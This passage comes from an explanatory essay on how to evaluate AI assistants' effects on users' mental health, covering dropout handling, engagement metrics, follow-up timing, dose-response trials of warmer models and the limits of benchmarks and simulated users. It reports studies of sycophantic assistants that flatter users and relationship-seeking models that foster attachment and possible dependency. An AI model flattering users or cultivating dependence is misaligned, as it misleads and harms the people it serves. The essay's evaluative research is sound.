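The effect of using the assistant for the whole trial depends on how dropouts would have fared had they continued, which nobody observed. ICH warns that the effect "if all subjects had been able to continue" means little until researchers specify what would have made them continue. People who continued because of daily reminders might benefit less than people who continued because the assistant had become more useful.

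A narrower version is easier to estimate. Suppose a trial compares the assistant with a waiting list and finds an advantage of 4 points, but 30% of the people offered the assistant never open it. If an unopened assistant has no effect, and nobody on the waiting list can get access, the whole advantage comes from the other 70%, whose average effect is 4 ÷ 0.7, or about 5.7 points. This calculation doesn't work when the comparison group gets a sham, because people who would ignore the assistant might have used the sham and benefited from the attention they received.

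ICH describes other options, including counting anyone who stops as a treatment failure, or looking only at outcomes while people are still using the treatment. The second can be useful for studying safety, but Heinrich and colleagues point out that it misses harm that occurs soon after someone stops, such as a suicide attempt by someone the treatment had not helped. A safety count that ends when a user deletes the assistant would also miss such harm.

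### An app that people used more

Many companies report how much people use their product, partly because they have complete data on it. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more use meant more improvement. The study randomly assigned 540 adults in the United States with raised scores for anxiety or depression to either Limbic Care, an app built on language models (322 people), or digital workbooks in PDF form (218 people). Both taught the same CBT course for six weeks. The app taught it through conversation and also let people talk freely about their problems.

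The researchers encouraged everyone to use the materials four times a week, but paid them only for answering weekly questionnaires.

| | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| **Engagement** | | |
| Times opened in six weeks | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use in six weeks | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Minutes of use in week 6 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| **Symptoms** | | |
| Improvement in anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.46 points | 3.13 points |
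| Improvement in depression (PHQ-9) | 2.67 points | 2.68 points |

People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it. Some of this gap may be because 10% of workbook users printed theirs, and the researchers couldn't track use on paper. But app users' symptoms improved no more than workbook users' did. Anxiety improved slightly more in the workbook group, but the difference was not significant and may be partly regression to the mean, since that group started out more anxious.

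This finding of no difference is more informative than many. The confidence intervals for the weekly rates of change imply that the groups differed by less than a point on either scale after six weeks. About 83% of each group answered the final questionnaire, even though most had nearly stopped using the materials by then. The app's non-responders would need to have improved by about 6 points more than the workbook's (1 ÷ 0.17) for the missing 17% to hide a one-point advantage for the app.

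The trial has weaknesses. The improvements in the table use each person's most recent score, which amounts to carrying the last observation forward, although the main analysis used mixed models. The researchers excluded nine people in the workbook group who had been exposed to both treatments, so the analysis didn't include everyone randomised. They also replaced a planned outcome, therapy completion, with time spent, because they couldn't tell which pages of the PDF people had read. Limbic, the company behind the app, also produced the workbook, but this is less worrying because the app didn't outperform the workbook on symptoms.

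McFadyen and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who spent longer on their materials improved faster. They take this as a sign that the materials helped and that the improvement was not only regression to the mean. But people who are starting to feel better may have more energy for exercises, and motivated people may both use the materials more and recover sooner. The randomised comparison is better evidence. The app nearly quadrupled the time people spent, yet the app group did not improve more, which suggests that the extra time was not what helped. People may learn less from a minute of chat than from a minute of reading, but in that case minutes are a poor measure of treatment.

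The same caution applies to the app's guided sessions, which explore a problem and then suggest an exercise. People who chose to do more sessions had larger improvements in anxiety but not in depression. McFadyen and colleagues call this finding exploratory and suggest a trial that randomly gives people access to the feature.

Without an untreated group, the trial can't show whether either treatment worked. The researchers argue that the improvement of about 2.7 points was larger than is typical for people on a waiting list. But people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by about as much on the PHQ-9 in four weeks, and by more in eight.

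Higher use could still help patients, for example by keeping them in touch with a clinic while they wait for a therapist, as McFadyen and colleagues suggest. A trial would need to measure that benefit separately. Low use isn't always a failure, since an assistant that quickly solves somebody's problem gives them less reason to come back. *Digital therapeutics for mental health* notes that there is no standard definition of meaningful engagement.

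### Ratings from the people who stayed

A rating collected inside an assistant comes only from people who are still using it. Suppose 200 people try an assistant, and half would rate it 9 out of 10 and the other half 5. The average is 7. If 10 of the enthusiasts and 50 of the others leave, the average among those who remain is

(90 × 9 + 50 × 5) ÷ 140 = 7.6.

The rating has risen even though nobody changed their mind. A company that tracked it every month might conclude that its product was improving, or that people grow to like the product over time.

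Limbic Care's users could rate individual conversations in the app. They marked 615 as helpful, 105 as unhelpful and one as harmful. People who had lost interest had few conversations to rate, and those who disliked the app most may have had none. The weekly questionnaires went to everyone, including people who had stopped using their materials. In their answers, app users rated the app as easier to use and more personal than workbook users rated the workbook, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how useful they found their materials.

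Retention figures don't show why some users left or whether those who stayed are benefiting. If 40% of an assistant's users are still active after three months, the other 60% may have recovered, got bored or become too ill to continue. Comparing the mood of users in their third month with that of new users is also unreliable, because many of the people who were doing badly have already left by then.

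### How to follow up people who left

The simplest precaution is to measure outcomes outside the assistant, on a fixed date. Heinrich and colleagues suggest telephone interviews, which don't depend on people still using the program and may make them feel more committed to answering. They also warn against tying the final questionnaire to the completion of a course, because participants may then answer when they feel ready instead of at the planned time.

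Paying participants to complete questionnaires but not to use the product, as the Limbic Care trial did, keeps them in the study without changing how they use it. Paying them to use the product, or sending reminders that ordinary users wouldn't get, would make the results less applicable to ordinary use. ICH makes the same distinction between keeping people in a trial and preventing events that would normally occur in practice.

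Researchers should also ask people why they stopped using the assistant. ICH points out that a trial may record people as "lost to follow-up" when they stopped treatment because it wasn't working. A single question, sent after someone has been inactive for a week, could distinguish people who left because they felt better from those who left because the assistant kept telling them what they wanted to hear.

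If following up every leaver costs too much, researchers can choose some at random and try hard to reach them. Suppose they reach 30 of the 60 people who left the assistant in the invented trial. With a standard deviation of 5, the average improvement of those 30 has a standard error of 5 ÷ √30 = 0.9 points. Leavers make up 30% of the group, so this adds only 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 points of error to the group's average. Reaching 30 people could therefore correct most of an error of 1.5 points, provided that they resemble the leavers who can't be reached.

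The callers should also phone people who stopped using the sham, with the same script and persistence, because a friendly call may itself lift someone's mood. Anyone who has withdrawn from the study has the right to be left alone, so researchers can only report how many withdrew from each group, when they withdrew and any reasons they chose to give.

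## Length of follow-up and amount of use

The timing of a trial's measurements can change which of two assistants looks better. Some helpful treatments are unpleasant at first. A man who fears social situations may have to go to a party in the second week of therapy, and he will probably feel worse that evening than if he had stayed home. Flattery, by contrast, pleases people immediately. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people kept finding the sycophantic assistant more helpful but ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

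### Three times to measure

A rating taken right after a session measures how the conversation felt. A score at the end of treatment shows how people are doing while they are still in treatment or have just stopped. A follow-up score, weeks or months later, shows whether any gains last.

Suppose the assistant in the invented trial asks users to face things they have been avoiding, while the sham only sympathises. The table shows how average improvement on the PHQ-9 might change over time.

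| | Assistant | Sham | Assistant's advantage | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Week 1** | 0.5 points | 2.0 points | −1.5 points | −0.3 |
| **Week 8 (end of treatment)** | 6.0 points | 5.0 points | 1.0 point | 0.2 |
| **Week 26 (follow-up)** | 6.5 points | 6.5 points | None | 0 |

A company would choose the sham if it stopped measuring after one week, but the assistant if it stopped after eight. By week 26 neither has an advantage, because the sham's users have caught up, as the comparison group largely did in the trial of the break-up chatbot *overit*.

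Feeling better sooner still has value, which researchers can count by averaging the advantage over the whole period. If the advantage changes steadily between measurements, it adds up to −0.75 point-weeks in the first week, −1.75 in the next seven and +9 in the last 18. The total is 6.5 point-weeks, an average advantage of 0.25 points over the 26 weeks. Before seeing any results, researchers should choose whether to use this average or the advantage on a single date.

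A course of therapy has an end, so researchers know when to take the second and third measurements. Anat Schoshani and colleagues measured students after 12 weeks of treatment and again three months after it ended, according to ReachMD. Use of most assistants has no set end, so researchers can either take the assistant away and measure what people have learned to do without it, or pick a date while people are still using it and measure whether having it is good for them.

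Long follow-up also needs a comparison group that lasts. Once people on a waiting list get the treatment, researchers can no longer use them to estimate how users would have fared without it.

### A month with a warmer or colder model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how reactions to an assistant change over time. The researchers recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to talk to the language model Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomised how strongly the model acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. At one extreme, it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, and at the other it was formal and distant. They also randomised whether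 people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

Kirk and colleagues controlled the model's behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a trait in the form the model uses internally. Adding a positive multiple of the vector to the model's internal activity as it writes strengthens the trait, and adding a negative multiple weakens it. They used five multiples: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In their tests, steering was harder for users to override than written instructions, which a user could undo by asking the model to talk like a close friend.

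The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. A positive figure means that the relationship-seeking versions scored higher.

| What the researchers measured | Difference |
|---|---|
| **After each conversation (0 to 100)** | |
| How engaging the model was, first session | 11 points |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | 4 points |
| How helpful it was, average | 0.2 points (not significant) |
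| Positive mood, average | 2.5 points |
| **Each week (0 to 100)** | |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points |
| Feeling understood by the model | 10.3 points |
| **After four weeks** | |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0 to 100) | 5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | 0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The gap in engagingness narrowed because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the others rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, the gap narrowed by 19 × 0.36 = 6.8 points. If the trend had continued, the gap would have disappeared in a little over two more weeks, but nobody measured whether it did. A company that compared the versions in a single session would have overestimated how much people would prefer the relationship-seeking ones after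 a month.

Kirk and colleagues found that sadness at the end of each week's conversations, which they call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.9 points per week, and faster with the more relationship-seeking versions of the model. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. This isn't necessarily harmful, since people are also sad to finish a good evening class. The researchers are more concerned that the sadness grew while people felt less and less understood by the model, whereas in a good friendship, attachment grows as the friendship becomes more rewarding.

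The measure of emotional health consisted mainly of questions about depression, anxiety and well-being, and the measure of social health covered loneliness and contact with other people. The confidence intervals run from −0.05 to 0.05 for emotional health and from −0.02 to 0.10 for social health, so the trial is good evidence that four weeks of extra warmth made little difference to either. The warmer versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

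These results compare warmer models with colder ones. Everyone in the month-long trial talked to an AI, so the results can't show whether daily conversations are better or worse than none. Participants also completed the last questionnaires in the final session, so the trial can't show how long the sadness lasted.

The trial also can't fully separate warmth from flattery, because its warmer versions were probably more sycophantic. On tests of sycophancy, the model's score rose from 37% at a multiple of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of multiples.

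### More warmth, up to a point

Most trials compare a treatment with its absence. A dose-response design gives different groups different amounts, so that researchers can draw a curve of the outcome against the dose. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves of the form

outcome = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³,

where λ is the multiple of the steering vector. If c and d are zero, each step in warmth has the same effect. Otherwise the curve can bend, and it did. Of the five versions, people found the moderately warm one (λ = 0.5) the most engaging, grew most attached to it and were most inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards. The warmest version did less well, perhaps because people find it off-putting when a machine claims a lot of feelings.

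A trial of only two versions can miss such a curve. Suppose people's rating of a model is 50 + 8λ − 8λ². The unmodified model and the warmest one both score 50, so a trial comparing them would suggest that warmth makes no difference, although the version halfway between them scores 52.

The shape also matters for deciding what to build. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched Llama modified at a multiple of 0.28, a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to the version that people found most engaging. A company that kept adjusting its model to users' ratings would probably stop near the peak, where attachment was also highest.

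The design's disadvantage is that dividing people into five groups makes comparisons between doses less precise. Each dose had about 400 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two doses. Fitting one curve to all five groups recovers some of the lost precision if the curve has roughly the right shape.

### One more person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their answers changed over the month. In 23%, liking for the model fell while separation distress rose. The researchers regard this as a possible early sign of dependency, because in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less.

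They report the effect of warmth on this pattern as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it).

The result was 23, so about 4.3 percentage points more people showed the pattern with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. With the reported odds ratio of 1.28, that difference implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%.

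The word "harm" is too strong here. The pattern combines two trends, and someone whose liking fell slightly and whose distress rose slightly counts as much as someone with large changes. The rise in distress also came mostly as the trial was ending. The estimate is uncertain too. Kirk and colleagues got a p-value of 0.025 from a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. An ordinary 95% interval would run from almost no difference to nearly 9 percentage points. The number needed to harm would then range from one so large that the effect hardly matters down to about 12.

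The evidence is stronger for warmth and personal topics combined. Discussing personal matters with a warmer model, compared with discussing policy with a colder one, had a number needed to harm of 11 (p = 0.002). This combination is closer to how people use AI companions.

### Did repetition cause the change?

Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. At the end of each trial, people could spend a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye to the model. After a month of conversations, 44% did so, and the odds were twice as high as after a single session. People who had discussed policy for a month also had better emotional health than people who had had one session, by 0.09 standard deviations, but people who had discussed personal matters for a month did not.

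The researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. Both groups came from the same pool, but people who sign up for 21 sessions may have more free time or like AI more. Differences between the groups therefore don't show that a month of use creates attachment, or that a month of political debate is good for people.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) has a similar limitation. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. They randomly assigned each person to a model given no information about them, one with memory of earlier sessions, or one given a profile based on a survey. How competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, changed over the five days, mostly regardless of personalisation. Personalisation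 did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the shared changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every participant had the same number of conversations, so there was no group with fewer to compare them with. The study's five research questions did not include whether the advice helped people, and five days would be a short time to find out. Someone who decides to set limits with a demanding sister, for example, might not see her in that time.

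### When heavy users are worse off

In another four-week trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and let them talk for longer if they chose (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

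People used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, though individual averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. Those who used it longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. Although this was a randomised trial, the finding is observational because the researchers did not assign how long each person used the chatbot.

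In the invented trial, such a link could arise without any harm. Suppose that extra minutes with the assistant have no effect, and that half of its 200 users have a bad month. They talk to it for 20 minutes a day and improve by 4 points. The other half have an ordinary month, talk to it for 5 minutes a day and improve by 8. Heavy users then improve by 4 points less than light users. If researchers had instead assigned people to 5 or 20 minutes at random, both groups would have had about the same mix of bad and ordinary months, and both would have improved by about 6 points.

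Critics of the study object that lonelier people probably used the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which partly addresses the problem. But questionnaires measure loneliness imperfectly, and a starting score can't account for later changes, such as a friend moving away in the second week.

Adjusting for time spent can also distort randomised comparisons. In the March 2025 version of the paper, users of either voice ended up slightly less lonely than text users who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But the expressive voice led people to use the chatbot for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Six minutes a day is therefore typical for the expressive voice but unusually heavy use for text. If lonely people use chatbots more, that alone could make the text users in this comparison look lonelier. Diel and colleagues'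 review reports that the assigned conditions in this trial had no significant effect.

The critics also argue that the impersonal conversations should have been the comparison condition, much like a placebo. Fang and colleagues instead compared both personal and impersonal conversations with conversations on topics people chose themselves, which could be either. Impersonal conversations are the better comparison for testing whether discussing personal matters has an effect. Free choice is closer to ordinary use, so it is suited to testing whether steering people towards personal topics would change anything.

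Loneliness fell slightly on average during the month, and the critics regard this as the study's main finding. It is no stronger as evidence of a chatbot's effect than the link with heavy use, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the fall.

### Six months with an app

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial in Mexico that partly randomised how much participants used an app and also found a lasting benefit. Mindsurf, the commercial app they studied, combines an AI agent trained in cognitive behavioural techniques with a mood diary and guided exercises. The researchers recruited 1,964 women with at least mild distress through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They gave 983 of them free access immediately and told the other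 981 to wait six months.

The group with the app had better mental health than the group without it, by about 0.30 standard deviations after one and two months and by 0.25 after six. Over the whole period, 50% of women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without. Severe depression was also less common with the app, so there was no sign that it harmed the women with the most severe symptoms. Women with access slept about ten minutes longer a night and missed slightly less work.

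The benefit lasted although most participants stopped using the app. The share using it fell from 82% in the first week to 36% in the eighth and about 10% in the last. Average use over six months was 242 minutes. A company that judged the app by retention would have considered it a failure.

After three months, Angelucci and colleagues randomly chose half of the women with access to keep the full app for another three months. These women used it for 68 minutes (39%) more than the others, but their mental health, sleep and habits were no better. This is much stronger evidence about the effect of more use than a comparison of heavy and light users.

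The result applies only to the later months, so it doesn't show that the first few hours were unnecessary. Most women had largely stopped by the time the extension began. With about 400 women per group answering at six months, the trial could also have missed a gain of less than about 0.2 standard deviations.

Angelucci and colleagues suggest that women learned habits from the app early on, such as doing breathing exercises and keeping a regular bedtime, and kept them up. Women with access to the app reported more of these habits, which fits the explanation, but people who feel better may also find it easier to keep a routine.

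Women with access to the app were 35% more likely than women without it to have seen a therapist in the previous month, and the gap grew over time. The researchers suggest that the app made symptoms manageable enough for some women to seek more help. They estimate that therapist visits account for at most 5% of the improvement in mental health.

The trial's main weakness is that the comparison group was a waiting list, so hope or polite answers could explain some of the benefit. To test for politeness, the researchers told a random subset of women what the study was meant to show, and this didn't increase the measured benefit. That result is evidence against politeness as an explanation, but weaker evidence against hope. The trial also tested the app as a whole, so it can't show how much the AI agent contributed.

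### A year with a maternal health chatbot

The longest trial compared Rosie, a maternal health chatbot, with a monthly delivery of children's books and found no difference in depression or anxiety after a year. An early benefit might have faded by then, but the trial found no sign of one. Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*, a summary of the trial's registration, lists surveys at the start, partway through, and at the end. Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, reports that analyses of the whole period agreed with the results at 12 months.

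Participants' median scores at the start were only 3 on the PHQ-9 and 2 on the GAD-7, so many had little room to improve. The chatbot also made no detectable difference to emergency visits, postnatal check-ups, contraception or sleep.

One result favoured the books. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, those with the chatbot reported 40% more pregnancy complications than those with the books (95% interval 2% to 92%). The chatbot may have taught people to recognise symptoms that others overlooked. Alternatively, the result may be due to chance, since the trial tested many outcomes and the analyses of the whole period did not show the same difference.

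Among people who had the chatbot, heavier users slept half an hour longer but scored 1.6 points higher on anxiety. Citing only one of these figures could make the chatbot look helpful or harmful, and the researchers rightly draw no causal conclusion from either. They also paid people $0.50 per question, up to $45, so heavy use may partly have reflected a need for money.

A very small trial can settle little, however long it lasts. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* reports that after three months of a pilot, depression scores had fallen by 0.67 points among 15 women with the chatbot and 0.15 among 13 with the books. One woman in the chatbot group went from 4 to 12, which alone raised the group's average by 8 ÷ 15 = 0.53 points, about as much as the whole difference between the groups.

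Length of follow-up is unlikely to explain why the main Rosie trial and the Mexican trial reached different results, since the Mexican app helped within a month and Rosie had no detectable effect at any point. The Mexican trial recruited women in distress, gave them an app designed to relieve that distress and compared them with women on a waiting list. Rosie mainly answered questions about maternal and infant health for people, most of whom had few symptoms.

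Long trials also have a bigger drawback for assistants than for therapies, because developers may replace a model several times before the results are out. The first participants joined the Rosie trial in October 2023, and the news reports of its results date from December 2026. For the invented trial, a reasonable compromise would be to publish the eight-week result as soon as it is ready, keep both groups on their original versions until week 26, and treat the early result as provisional until then.

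## Whether benchmarks and simulated users can stand in for trials

Even a short trial can be out of date by the time its results appear, because companies release new leading models every few weeks. Bean and colleagues collected their data on medical decisions in less than eight weeks in 2024, but when they published the results in February 2026, the makers of all three models they tested had released newer ones.

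A developer choosing between two versions of a model due next month can't wait for a trial to finish. Many developers therefore score transcripts against a checklist or have a language model play the user. Either method can give an answer within days, but the answer is useful only if it predicts the result of a trial.

### What medicine asks of a surrogate

Medical researchers have long used surrogate measures, quick measurements that replace the outcome that matters. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of counting a type of immune cell instead of deaths from AIDS. A good surrogate makes a trial shorter, smaller and cheaper.

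A treatment can improve a substitute measure and still increase deaths. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of them, encainide and flecainide, on 1,498 patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

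In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do. According to *Informed decision‐making*, Prentice wanted a test of the treatment's effect on the surrogate to be a valid test of its effect on the real outcome too. Statisticians usually turn this into four criteria:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the real outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the real outcome.
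4. Among people with the same surrogate score, those who had the treatment fare no differently from those who didn't.

The heart drugs failed the fourth, because they did something to patients that the count of extra beats didn't capture.

An assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose a benchmark scores transcripts from 0 to 100 for how well the assistant encourages users to think for themselves, and that

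improvement = a + 0.1 × benchmark score + c × version,

where version is 1 for people using a new version of the assistant and 0 for people using the old one. The fourth criterion requires c to be zero. If it is, a new version that scores 20 points higher will improve users' PHQ-9 scores by an extra 2 points. But suppose the new version earns its higher score by answering every request with a question, which annoys people, and c is −3. Its users then do 1 point worse, even though higher scores go with more improvement in both groups. Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox.

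Meeting the criteria in one trial isn't proof either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, thoughtful users may get better replies from an assistant and also recover faster. A single trial also rarely has enough people to check the fourth criterion, according to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*.

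### What validation would take

A more practical method is to run trials of several assistants and plot each one's effect on the benchmark against its effect on users. If the points lie close to a line, the benchmark can predict the next assistant's effect on users. Here are five invented trials, each comparing a different assistant with a sham.

| Assistant | Advantage on the benchmark | Advantage on the PHQ-9 |
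|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 points | 0.2 points |
| **B** | 10 points | 1.4 points |
| **C** | 15 points | 0.6 points |
| **D** | 20 points | 1.8 points |
| **E** | 25 points | 1.0 point |

The best-fitting line is

advantage on the PHQ-9 = 0.4 + 0.04 × advantage on the benchmark.

The results of the five trials predict that a sixth assistant with a 20-point advantage on the benchmark will help users by 1.2 points. But they are so scattered that the 95% interval for the result of a similar trial of the sixth assistant runs from −1.1 to 3.5, so the developer has learned almost nothing. With 200 people per group, more than half of this scatter could be chance variation in the trials. Validation therefore needs more and larger trials, with assistants that differ as much as those the benchmark will later be used to evaluate.

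*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that even a well-designed benchmark cannot by itself establish whether its proxy outcomes match real ones.

### Three substitutes for a trial

None of the three tools below has had this kind of validation. *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) introduced Cognitive Atrophy Bench, in which clinically trained reviewers rate models' replies. ImpactBench, described in MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, uses a language model to do the rating. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) went further and simulated patients, their treatment and its results.

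| | What goes in | What comes out | What people have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive Atrophy Bench** | 1,576 real counselling conversations, with new replies from five models | A risk index from 0 to 1 | Reviewers' ratings matched those of experts 78.8% of the time |
| **ImpactBench** | 48,540 conversations between ten models and simulated users | Pass rates on 809 measures of behaviour | The majority view of outside experts matched the AI judge's in 83.3% of cases |
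| **Simulated patients** | 15 invented patients with alcohol problems, offered four weekly sessions | Recovery and alliance scores, and counts of harmful events | Nine raters scored the patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5 |

Badawi and colleagues use "cognitive atrophy" to mean a pattern in which an assistant's replies take over coping and decisions that users could manage themselves. Reviewers rate 20 features, such as how directive a reply is and whether it asks open questions, and highlight the words that support each rating. All five models scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on single messages. In longer conversations, the models tended to ask fewer open questions as the conversation continued.

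The reviewers' agreement with experts shows that trained people can recognise these behaviours, but not that the behaviours weaken anybody's thinking. Badawi and colleagues state that they did not measure cognitive change or harm. The clients in the longer conversations were talking to human therapists, so their later messages can't show how they would have reacted to the models. The index also counts direct advice as a risk, which makes sense in counselling but less so when somebody just needs to know which form to fill in.

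ImpactBench covers a wider range of behaviour, including privacy, health and learning. For each measure, a language model plays a user in six scenarios and tries to pressure the assistant into failing. A second model then judges whether the behaviour occurred. The assistants showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided undesirable ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided undesirable behaviour in only 16.3% of tests. They often failed by doing students' thinking for them.

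A trial supports the concern about learning, since the Turkish students who practised with GPT Base, which gave them answers, did worse in their exams. Few of the other measures are likely to have such evidence. The outside experts also disagreed considerably about some behaviours, so the AI judge had no clear standard to match on those. MIT Media Lab says the scores are "not direct measures of downstream effects on users" and that linking them to real outcomes is an essential next step.

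Tests with simulated patients come closest to imitating a trial. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, plays each patient and updates ten states, such as hopelessness and craving, after every message. After each session, it fills in the Working Alliance Inventory as the patient. It then writes a diary of the patient's week and determines whether anything bad happened, from an argument to a relapse or suicide.

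Steenstra and colleagues ran 30 courses of treatment in each of six conditions. In one, the therapist was a deliberately cruel AI, and every patient quit after a single session. In another, used for comparison, patients read an official booklet about drinking. Of the other five conditions, the booklet had the most harmful events (489) and ChatGPT without special instructions had the fewest (217). Telling ChatGPT to use motivational interviewing, an established therapy for addiction, raised its count to 362.

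Simulated patients treated by ChatGPT suffered less than half as much harm as those given a booklet, but they don't behave much like real patients. Those given the booklet averaged 16 harmful events each in at most four weeks. Leaving out the cruel AI, 13 of the 150 courses of treatment ended in suicide, almost 9%, which is far above anything seen in ordinary outpatient care. The model was instructed to pick plausible harmful events from a list, which may have made it more likely to find some.

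Recovery scores also fell among the simulated patients given the booklet, whereas real comparison groups usually improve. Simulated patients sign up in an unusually bad week and then return to normal only if the model generates that pattern. A simulation that leaves out recovery without treatment will make almost any treatment look better than a booklet.

The nine raters, who all knew about treating addiction, judged whether the simulated patients were believable. They weren't asked whether real patients would have responded the same way to each treatment, and they couldn't have known.

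### Lifelike answers and accurate effects

Simulated people can give realistic answers without showing how a treatment would change them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, demonstrated this with an earlier experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries, which tested 11 ways of influencing views and actions on climate change. Three language models predicted each participant's answers from a profile of that person.

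The models' predicted answers were off by about 25 points out of 100, nearly as good as those of simple statistical methods. But their estimates of the treatments' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the statistical methods. The estimated effects were hardly more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic (a correlation of 0.10). Showing the models real answers from similar people made their predicted answers more realistic, but made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

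The simulated people's actions also matched their beliefs too closely. Belief and action correlated at 0.11 among the real participants but at 0.39 in one model's basic simulation. In a test of an assistant, a simulated user who agrees that an apology is a good idea may therefore be much more likely to make one than a real user who agrees. The three models were small and are now old, so newer ones may do better.

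Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, found a similar problem with 16 simulated personas, all played by GPT-4.1. The personas played a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate, and the treatment raised the chance of another round from 10% to 90%. Their average cooperation was within a broad reference range set in advance in three of four conditions, and missed it by 0.011 in the fourth. The treatment appeared to raise cooperation by 8 percentage points, but the interval ran from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of 33, so the personas passed most of the checks without showing whether the treatment worked.

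That study used few games per persona and did not involve therapy, so it provides little evidence about how well simulations could do. It does show that a check on averages is easy to pass. In a separate test without personas, changing the wording and position of one instruction moved cooperation from 0 to 37 out of 40, which suggests that a simulated effect can depend heavily on how researchers phrase the treatment.

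Bean and colleagues repeated their medical trial with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated users chose the right action 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for real people, and named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with less than 34.5% for real users of the models. They also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated users chose the right action either every time or never, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real users' success. Exam questions on the same conditions predicted real users' results no better. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

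Simulated users have done badly on other tasks too. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tried to reproduce how often people rely on an AI's answer instead of looking it up. Their best simulation was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. It predicted the differences between subjects, such as law and mathematics, less accurately than assuming no differences would have. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated and real customers of a shopping assistant in four countries. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the assistant's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones.

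Asking a language model to forecast a trial's result may work better than having it simulate 400 participants. Nakajima cites research by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which a model forecast 469 effects from descriptions of 70 survey experiments. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real results, though they overestimated the effects. But survey experiments usually last minutes, and it is unclear whether a model could forecast the effect of using an assistant for two months.

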